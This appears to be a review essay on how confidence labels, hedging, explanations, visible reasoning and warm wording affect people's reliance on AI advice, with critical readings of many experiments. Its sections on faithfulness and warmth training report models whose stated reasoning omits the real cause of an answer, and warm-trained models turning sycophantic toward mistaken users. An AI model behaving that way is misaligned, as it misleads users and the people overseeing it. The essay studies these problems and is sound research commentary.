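The AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence was well calibrated, 7.2 points when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident. People accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and only 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. They had received no feedback on their answers, so they had little basis for judging whether the AI's confidence matched its accuracy.

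*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, reports a larger effect. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. Each piece of advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with "calibrated" labels and by only 2 on those with "miscalibrated" labels.

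In their experiment, Fregosi and colleagues called a confidence label calibrated if right advice carried high confidence or wrong advice carried low confidence, and miscalibrated in the reverse cases. Calibration is normally a property of many answers together. A well-calibrated AI that states 90% confidence will still be wrong one time in ten, and under the experiment's definition each of those errors would count as miscalibrated.

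The 18-point difference is therefore between labels that always point the right way and labels that always point the wrong way. It shows that people follow confidence labels, but it probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary miscalibration. Li and colleagues' figure of about five points is a better estimate, at least for an AI whose confidence is off by ten points. The two sets of puzzles also differed, and everyone saw them in the same order, so some of the 18 points may come from differences in difficulty.

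Participants rated the usefulness of each piece of advice on a four-point scale. Sounding confident raised the AI's ratings much more than being confident at the right times. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, while the difference between calibrated and miscalibrated advice was only 0.12.

### Telling people about the problem

A person who knows that an AI's confidence runs ten points too high could correct for it by subtracting ten. Li and colleagues tested a similar idea in a second experiment with another 126 people. They told participants before a practice round whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and told them during the round whether each answer was right. This time, about three-quarters of the people with a badly calibrated AI recognised the problem.

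People's decisions were no better overall than in the first experiment. With the overconfident AI, they accepted less wrong advice but rejected more right advice. The gain in accuracy rose from 7.2 to 8.0 points with the overconfident AI and from 6.5 to 7.0 with the underconfident AI, but neither change was statistically significant. People came to trust the AI's answers less instead of correcting its confidence scores, although the answers were as accurate as before.

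The warning itself may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, which is twice the gap of the AI that participants used. Participants also learned that AI's true accuracy at the end of the practice round, but a more exact warning might have worked better.

Describing an AI's weaknesses in general terms seems to do even less. For *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) recruited 418 UK adults to assess an AI that checks photographs for skin cancer. Each participant read one of five introductions, one of which showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's result. Participants then rated their trust in each of 15 predictions the AI had made.

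People who learned of this weakness did not differ reliably from the others in overall trust after the researchers controlled for differences such as a general tendency to trust AI. Their ratings of individual predictions did differ from those of people who had read the most basic introduction, but the effect was small and depended on the measure. This makes sense, because knowing that blur can mislead an AI isn't enough to tell whether it has done so this time. The researchers measured what people thought of the predictions, not whether they would have acted on them.

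Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, but participants never learned which predictions were right. Ventura and colleagues suggest that people nonetheless noticed how good the AI was, because the set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was. However, they measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance. Because the AI performed better in some sets than in others, that distance would vary between sets even if everyone gave the same ratings. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

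### How often current models admit ignorance

An AI can also signal doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that independently tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those where it admitted that it didn't know.

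Leading models differ widely on this measure. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, the setting at which the model does the most work on each question, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

In an invented example, two assistants can each correctly answer 60 of 100 hard questions. One guesses on 51% of the other 40, adding about 20 wrong answers, so 75% of the answers it gives are right (60 out of 80). The other guesses on 4%, adding about 2 wrong answers, so 97% of the answers it gives are right (60 out of 62).

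Someone who has used an assistant that rarely guesses for months may reasonably have learned to trust its answers. If they switch to one that guesses often and keep that habit, they will accept many wrong answers. Someone switching the other way may keep checking answers that hardly need it. A fluent answer doesn't alert either user to the difference, and their trust would be badly calibrated to the new assistant even if it had matched the old one perfectly.

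The same thing can happen when a user stays with one company's models. GPT-6 Astra's 51% was a sharp drop from the 92% that Artificial Analysis reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, also an OpenAI model. A user whose assistant updates automatically may not know that its behavior has changed.

These rates come from deliberately hard questions, so users with everyday questions will get fewer wrong answers from any of these models. The rates also don't show whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy when it does answer.

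The way developers score models can encourage guessing. If a test only counts right answers, a guess can raise the score but never lower it, so a model should always guess. The AA-Omniscience net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and a refusal does not change the score. A guess with probability p of being right then gains p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 50%.

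### Why hedging everything doesn't help

A low hallucination rate is not enough to make an assistant useful, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. In September 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. Hedging has the same problem. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions:

| Answers the AI hedges | Share right among hedged answers | Share right among the rest |
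|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% |
| All 100 | 80% | – |
| 30, including 15 of the 20 errors | 50% | 93% |

If the AI hedges every answer or none, the user can't tell which to check. If it hedges selectively, the user can find three-quarters of the errors by checking 30 answers.

Too much hedging can also make people less willing to use an AI. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the AI hedged half its answers at random, people who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use it in future at 2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 for people who saw no hedges. Hedging more answers flags more of the errors but also casts doubt on more of the right answers, so how much an AI should hedge depends on how harmful an unflagged error would be.

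## Whether explanations help people catch errors

Explanations might help users check an AI's answers, whereas confidence scores can only help them choose which answers to check. If people can see why an AI recommended something, they could accept the advice when the reasons are good and reject it when they are bad. For this to work, wrong advice has to come with visibly worse reasons than right advice, and users have to read the reasons closely enough to notice.

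### Kinds of explanation

Researchers have tested five main kinds:

- Highlighted features mark the parts of the input that most influenced the result. For text, a common method called LIME runs the AI on many altered copies with some words missing, and estimates how much each word contributed. For images, the highlights cover pixels, as in the skin-cancer AI that Ventura and colleagues tested.
- Similar examples are past cases with known outcomes. The system searches its data for the closest matches to the new case, and the user judges whether the resemblance is real.
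- Written reasons support the answer in ordinary language. Chatbots usually add them without being asked.
- Sources are links or passages that the user can compare with the answer.
- Visible reasoning is the text that some language models produce before their final answer, working through the problem in steps. Many products show only a summary of it.

Highlighted features and visible reasoning are supposed to show how the AI reached its answer. Sources give evidence about whether the answer is right. Written reasons can also give such evidence, even if the AI reached the answer another way.

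### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Early experiments seemed encouraging, because people often did better with explained advice than they did alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with the AI more would have raised their scores.

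They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. The reviews had words highlighted, and the law school questions came with a sentence or two of reasoning written by a person.

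On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights explaining the answer scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the other two. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

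Book reviews were an exception, where explanations raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy for people to spot, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught people to be wary.

Better explanations did not solve the problem. Highlights chosen by a person worked no better than those chosen by software. When the AI's confidence was low, highlighting the evidence for both possible answers made people agree less with the AI's answer. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because people can doubt an answer without knowing the right one.

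### Making people think first

People may not read explanations closely, and may treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. If so, a design that makes people think before or while they see the advice should help them catch errors. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach, called cognitive forcing, with 199 people. Participants picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

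Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they had to click to see the suggestion, or answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds. The results for picking out the ingredient were:

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
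| Chose correctly over all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, and these figures imply that people using the designs did worse on the rest, choosing correctly about 67% of the time instead of 72%. They were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, since they rejected a much larger share of the wrong suggestions and only a slightly larger share of the right ones. But right suggestions were three times as common, so the losses nearly cancelled the gains. On the meals the AI got wrong, people using the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI.

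Forcing also seems to make a system less pleasant to use. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64. Trust and the wish to use the system often were slightly lower, but those differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, and concluded that designs which reduce over-reliance tend to be less popular. But people inclined to trust an AI may accept more of its errors whatever the design, which could also explain the correlation.

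Forcing may not work on every task, since answering first increased over-reliance in Spillner and colleagues' experiment.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who skip the explanation may be making a reasonable choice. Checking takes effort, and people weigh that effort against what they expect to gain:

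value of checking = chance that the AI is wrong × loss avoided by catching the error

If the AI has a 10% chance of being wrong and an error would cost 10, checking is worth 1. A person will skip a check that costs 2 and do one that costs 0.5. If an error would cost 50, checking is worth 5 and even the expensive check makes sense. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time and an error costs 10, checking is worth 0.1 and neither check does. (This assumes that a check always finds the error. One that finds half of them is worth half as much.)

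An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes the AI's answer much easier to check. In many experiments, the explanations didn't make checking much easier. For example, reading and assessing an argument about a law school question takes about as much effort as answering the question.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

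The highlighted route made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance in the largest (50 by 50 squares), because following a line is much easier than solving a big maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") gave the same information but were harder to check, and people who received them relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who received no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the fifteen people who saw this never accepted a wrong suggestion. People also over-relied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

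This is good evidence that over-reliance depends on how much effort checking takes and how much it is rewarded. But the mazes were an ideal case, because every wrong answer came with an error that anyone could see. Explanations in everyday use seldom expose mistakes so clearly.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, the user can confirm the answer at a glance. But if an AI calls a film review positive and highlights three admiring phrases, the user still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible.

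An explanation can be enough to answer one question but not another. For example, a highlighted route through a maze proves that the maze has a way out, but not that the route is the shortest. To verify that, a person would also need to see the best routes to the other exits. Similarly, an AI's argument for one job offer does little to show that the offer is better than the others.

Fok and Weld compared results on 29 tasks from earlier research. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of the tasks, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people who saw just the AI's answers and confidence also achieved this. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification, which could have influenced their judgment.

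The two accounts also suggest that an explanation can make an answer easier to check and still lead people to check less, because it can make the answer seem more likely to be right. Suppose catching an error is worth 10 units of effort, and checking with the explanation takes 0.5. If the user thinks the answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, checking seems to be worth 1 unit, so the user checks. If a fluent explanation lowers that estimate to 4%, checking seems to be worth only 0.4, and the user skips it.

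### Reasons and sources in chatbot answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight yes-or-no factual questions and showed them answers, half of which were wrong, from a fictional language model. Each answer appeared alone, with a paragraph-long explanation supporting it, with links to sources, or with both an explanation and links.

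| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final answers right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer and both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answer agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. People accepted more wrong answers when they saw an explanation with the sources than when they saw the sources alone.

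Explanations also made people less curious. When the AI gave a wrong answer without support, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when the wrong answer came with an explanation. This fits the idea that a fluent explanation makes checking seem less necessary.

Sources helped people catch errors, but most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them and 20% for those who had no links. People chose whether to open the links, so the 13-point difference may partly reflect differences between those who did and those who didn't. Nearly two-thirds of the final answers were still wrong after people opened a source, which is discouraging because the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

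Some of the AI's explanations contradicted its wrong answers. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the AI said yes, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which would make the share about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction like this, and with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally in only three of the twelve questions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. A model that contradicted itself less would give users fewer of these clues, even if it were wrong just as often.

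People may check evidence more when it is easier to reach. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which 64% of participants opened both available evidence passages for every claim. The paper also reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance, and that participants often used the passages to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. The task may have encouraged participants to open the passages, because people who have agreed to check facts expect to look at evidence.

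### Visible reasoning

Visible reasoning gives people more to inspect, but they may also take its length and fluency as signs of quality. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested visible reasoning on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished high school and knew the basics but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. There were five groups of 25, and each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 as correct or incorrect. Half of the answers were correct.

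| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning makes people more likely to accept answers without helping them judge those answers, and that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so it also helped people tell them apart. Sensitivity, the signal detection measure of this ability, works out at about 0.57 for full reasoning, 0.54 for arguments on both sides and 0.16 for answers alone.

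The two formats differ mainly in bias, since people accepted more answers, both right and wrong, after full reasoning than after arguments on both sides. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. The comparison between the two formats is therefore uncertain, as is the apparent advantage of full reasoning over the summaries most companies show.

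Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Confusing reasoning may have been a useful warning, because most of the answers that came with it were wrong.

The layout of the reasoning also affects how well people catch errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with one error planted in some of the examples. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones, but were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they raised more false alarms about correct reasoning, and they often reported high trust and little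 willingness to check. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar pattern with flawed reasoning, where higher trust and agreement went with catching fewer errors.

### Effects on trust and on discrimination

Many studies of explanations measure only whether people trust the AI more or think better of it. In *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection*, Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2026) asked 397 people to use an AI's help to design an ideal partner for a joint task. Richer support, such as explanations, made the AI seem more capable, and people who thought it more intellectually capable relied on it more. These findings show how explanations can increase reliance, but not whether people relied on the right advice.

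Showing the evidence can also lower trust without much changing what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a system that links each claim in an AI's answer about academic papers to the evidence for it. In a test with 26 people, trust in the language model was 0.44 standard deviations lower with this system than with an ordinary interface, yet participants made few extra edits to the AI's text. The system's developers suggest that learning the new interface took up time people could have spent editing.

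Citations had a more useful effect in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), which reports two online experiments on claims about data. Citations made correct claims seem more accurate to people in one experiment and incorrect claims seem less accurate in the other. These changes could cancel out in an average trust score, which would hide the effect.

Across the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts of all kinds to improve appropriate reliance had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. That tally doesn't separate explanations from other measures or account for the size of each experiment, so it doesn't show how much explanations help. It does suggest that adding something to an AI's advice doesn't guarantee better decisions.

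### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Even a convincing explanation may not describe how the AI reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. One common test is to ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B and its explanation doesn't mention the professor, the explanation probably left out what changed the answer.

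Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without such tricks. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it in leading models of the time on ordinarily worded questions. Some models had consistent biases that their reasoning did not mention, and justified the resulting answers with other arguments. Others used clearly illogical shortcuts to simplify a problem. Models trained to reason before answering did better but had the same faults. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still gave accurate answers, so the text may help a model for reasons other than its readable meaning.

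Researchers disagree about how often reasoning is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so searching the text for the hint can mislead. Its experiments used fairly small models. *Lie to Me* (2026), which surveys earlier tests, concludes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so users can't assume that reasoning faithful on one kind of question will be faithful on another.

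For a single decision, it may not matter much whether an explanation describes how the answer was reached. The validity of a proof, for example, doesn't depend on how its author thought of it. Fok and Weld point out that people often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and that the justification is still useful if others can check it.

Faithfulness matters more when people use an explanation to decide how far to trust the AI next time. Suppose an AI recommends refusing a loan because the applicant's income is too low. A bank officer can confirm that the income is low and may agree with the refusal. But if the AI actually based its recommendation on the applicant's address, the officer will wrongly expect it to approve a richer applicant from the same street. The officer will also have no reason to suspect that the AI discriminates by neighbourhood.

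In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants predicted how a model would answer a follow-up question, before and after seeing its explanation of an earlier answer. Explanations could help when they stated a rule that the model applied. But some participants who had predicted correctly changed their minds because of a plausible detail that did not affect the model's answer.

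An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached an answer and still be useless for checking that answer. The complete list of a large model's numerical weights describes exactly how it computes its results, but nobody could use the list to decide whether a particular diagnosis is right. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how models reach their answers, can therefore help developers find faults and regulators audit a system without helping users judge its advice.

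## How warmth and apparent understanding change reliance

An AI can sound equally caring whether its advice is right or wrong, so a warm manner doesn't help users check the advice, whereas comparing the advice with an explanation sometimes does. Warmth is therefore more likely to change how readily people follow advice than how well they judge it.

Emotional intelligence in an AI can mean how accurately a model answers questions about emotions or how its manner affects users. Researchers measure accuracy with tests designed for people. They study the effects of manner by varying an AI's wording and recording how users respond.

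### Emotional intelligence tests for language models

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave five ability tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models chose the right answer 81% of the time on average, compared with 56% for people in the studies that first validated the tests. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests that were about as difficult for people as the originals.

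The emotional intelligence tests describe situations in words and ask what someone probably feels, or what response would help most. A high score shows that a model can pick the answers the test's developers consider right. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing about feelings, so their high scores aren't surprising.

The score doesn't show that a model will notice a feeling the user hasn't put into words, or give the most helpful response in a long conversation. It also doesn't measure whether the model is right about medicine or tax. Users may not distinguish between these abilities, and an AI that seems to understand them may also seem to know its subject.

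### Warm wording and switching answers

Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, tested whether an AI's understanding manner changes what people do with its advice. They recruited 462 working adults who had recently used generative AI. Each participant made six judgements about which of two countries, such as Germany or Colombia, had more people. After each choice, an AI recommended the other country, and participants could switch or keep their original answer.

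For about half the participants, the AI's message began "I can see why you may have chosen", followed by the country they had picked. The AI called their judgement understandable and claimed to take their perspective into account. It told the other participants that it had recorded their choice, then restated the task. Neither message gave any evidence about the populations.

| | Neutral message | Understanding message |
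|---|---|---|
| Switched after wrong advice | 24.2% | 32.3% |
| Switched after right advice | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Bias (c) | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The understanding message made people switch more often after both right and wrong advice. The increase looks larger for right advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The study was also too imprecise to show that the two increases were equal.

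The last two rows show sensitivity and bias, calculated from the group percentages with the signal detection formulas. Sensitivity was close to zero with either message, so people were about as likely to switch when the advice was wrong as when it was right. Bias fell by almost half, which means people became much more willing to accept advice.

This extra readiness to change answers did not make people more accurate. Their first answers were right 64% of the time. If that figure was the same in both groups, about 58% of final answers were right with either message. For every 100 judgements, the understanding message led people to correct about five more mistakes and to give up about five more right answers. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had ignored the AI, because it always disagreed with their first answers and most of those were right.

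The experiment can't show whether the AI's understanding manner changed people's ability to judge advice, because the advice was always right when the participant was wrong, and otherwise always wrong. People who switched more often after right advice may have known less about those countries, without judging the advice at all.

Part of this problem affects every experiment with two possible answers, since either the person or the AI must be right whenever they disagree. But in most such experiments the AI sometimes agrees with the person, and its advice may come with reasons or a confidence score. In this experiment, the messages for right and wrong advice differed only in the names of the countries, so people couldn't use the wording to tell which advice was right. A better test would set the AI's accuracy independently of the participants' answers. For example, researchers could give some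 people an AI that is right 60% of the time and others one that is right 90% of the time, and vary its manner within each group.

The experiment also can't show which part of the message mattered. The understanding message expressed approval, referred to the participant's perspective, sounded warmer and was slightly longer than the neutral one (34 words versus 28). Approval may have had the largest effect, since people may find it easier to abandon an answer that the AI has called understandable. The neutral message may also have discouraged switching, because "Your initial choice has been recorded" sounds rather final.

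Mizrak and colleagues propose a "halo", in which people treat signs that an AI understands them as signs that it knows the subject. Participants who found the AI more socially intelligent also rated it as more reliable and said they would give its opinion more weight. But they gave these ratings after making all six judgements, so those who had followed the AI may have rated it highly to justify doing so. A test of whether the message led to harmful switching through these impressions was inconclusive.

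### Conversational chatbots and false health claims

People may also be more willing to believe a friendly chatbot even when its claims are absurd. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State press release, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The researchers told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the chatbot more credible when its style was more conversational.

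The information was false, so any increase in credibility was harmful, and the experiment can't show whether a conversational style would have increased belief in true claims just as much. It also measured what people thought of the chatbot rather than what they did, and someone may find a chatbot credible without giving up chemotherapy.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to prompt people to check answers. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second group had to click a button that checked the answer against evidence, a third could choose to click it, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did so.

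Some people who clicked may already have been sceptical, so the fall in trust among them probably overstates the effect an optional button would have on everyone. Still, the button gave people evidence about the particular claim in front of them, while the icon only reminded them that AI can be wrong.

### Seeming to understand and seeming to feel

An AI can seem human in different ways, and these may affect reliance differently. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate how capable they thought ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and ten experience, such as happiness and fear. Average ratings were 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

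The participants also answered 40 questions about countries' populations and could change each answer after seeing advice. They believed the advice came from ChatGPT, but it came from earlier participants' answers and was right about 62% of the time. When the advice conflicted with their first answer, they switched 58% of the time.

People took ChatGPT's advice more often when they attributed more intelligence to it, but slightly less often when they attributed more emotional experience to it. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and therefore a poor source of facts.

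This result is compatible with the effect of the understanding message, although the two seem to conflict. The message implied that the AI could follow the participant's reasoning, which is closer to intelligence than to feeling, and didn't claim that the AI had emotions. People may follow an AI more readily because it seems to understand them, even if they don't think it feels anything.

The evidence from Colombatto and colleagues is correlational, so it can't show that making an AI seem more intelligent would make people follow its advice. The results may also differ for advice about a relationship or a bereavement, where an AI's capacity for feeling could seem more relevant than it does for population figures.

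Their study also shows that attitudes and behaviour can differ. People who thought ChatGPT more conscious reported more general trust in it (a correlation of 0.25) but took its advice slightly less often (−0.10). A questionnaire alone would have suggested that seeming conscious increases reliance. People who received more accurate advice were no more likely to take it, although they had no feedback on how good it was.

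Presenting an AI as having values of its own can reduce reliance on it. In an experiment reported in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short texts with AI suggestions. Seeing a chart of values attributed to the AI reduced the AI-written share of their texts by 20% on average. The chart may have worked by warning people about bias rather than by making the AI seem more human.

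Small signs of friendliness may have very little effect on trust. In one experiment, a simulated AI teammate helped people identify geographical locations and sometimes used emojis in its messages. The emojis did not significantly change how much people said they trusted it. But neither did the teammate's reliability, which should affect trust, so the ratings may have been too insensitive to detect an effect of emojis.

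### Emotional trust and the stakes

People may care less about warmth when more is at stake. For the student thesis *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su had 227 people read about a character who asked a chatbot about a security alert or wearing a mask. The chatbot gave the same advice in either a supportive or a precise style.

Supportive wording raised affective trust, but affective trust predicted following the advice only when the risk was low. Cognitive trust was the strongest predictor at both levels of risk. These results fit the idea that people facing a serious decision look for competence rather than comfort. However, Anna, the character receiving the advice, was a student in the low-risk stories and over 60 in the high-risk ones, so her age could explain some of the difference. Participants were also judging advice meant for someone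 else, so the chatbot's sympathy may have moved them less than it would move a worried person.

Researchers have begun to develop questionnaires specifically for emotional trust in AI. Briones-Llamoctanta, Garnique Hinostroza and colleagues (2026), in *Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)*, tested one with 605 Peruvian university students. Its 24 statements cover four areas:

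- whether the AI seems sincere
- whether it makes the user feel accepted
- whether it seems to recognise emotions
- whether the user feels a bond with it

The students' answers did not separate cleanly into these four areas. In an exploratory analysis, answers about recognising emotions and feeling a bond grouped together, although a model with all four areas fitted a second group of students' answers adequately. Answers were also extremely consistent across the whole questionnaire, so the total score may be more useful than the four separate ones.

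Like older measures of affective trust, the scale largely defines emotional trust as a belief about the AI rather than a feeling towards it. Of these students, 13% gave emotional support as their main reason for using AI.

### Training for warmth and the accuracy of answers

So far the AI's manner has changed while the quality of its advice stayed the same. In practice, making a model warmer can also make it less accurate and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken belief. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on thousands of chatbot replies that they had rewritten in a warmer style.

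An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which were to use empathy, reassurance, informal language and an inclusive "we" while keeping every factual detail the same. The training replies were therefore supposed to differ from the originals only in manner.

The warm models nevertheless made more mistakes. On questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average than that of the original models. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.) What the user wrote also changed the size of the gap:

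| User's message | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 points |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the AI | 5.2 points |
| Question with a mistaken belief | 11 points |

A warm model might therefore be least reliable with a user who is upset and wrong about something. That user may also be especially grateful for its sympathy and less inclined to check its answers.

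Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Three models trained on replies rewritten in a cold style did about as well as the originals, or better, so retraining alone was not the cause. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which did worse on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but this explained little of the gap. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

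The cause is still uncertain, but people who write warmly may also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and a model may learn the two habits together. The models tested are no longer current, and large developers may train warmth in ways that preserve accuracy better. The result shows that warmth can reduce accuracy, but not that it does so in every warm assistant.

Even a modest loss of accuracy could cancel the benefit of making people readier to follow a good AI. In the earlier example of reliance measures, users were right on 62 of 100 questions before they saw any advice, and the AI was right on 80. Suppose they switch at the rates that Mizrak and colleagues found, and that the warm AI's extra errors fall evenly across the questions it used to get right:

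| AI | Mistakes corrected | Right answers given up | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, 80% accurate | 7.9 | 2.9 | 67.0% |
| Warm, 80% accurate | 11.8 | 3.9 | 69.9% |
| Warm, 73% accurate | 10.8 | 5.3 | 67.5% |

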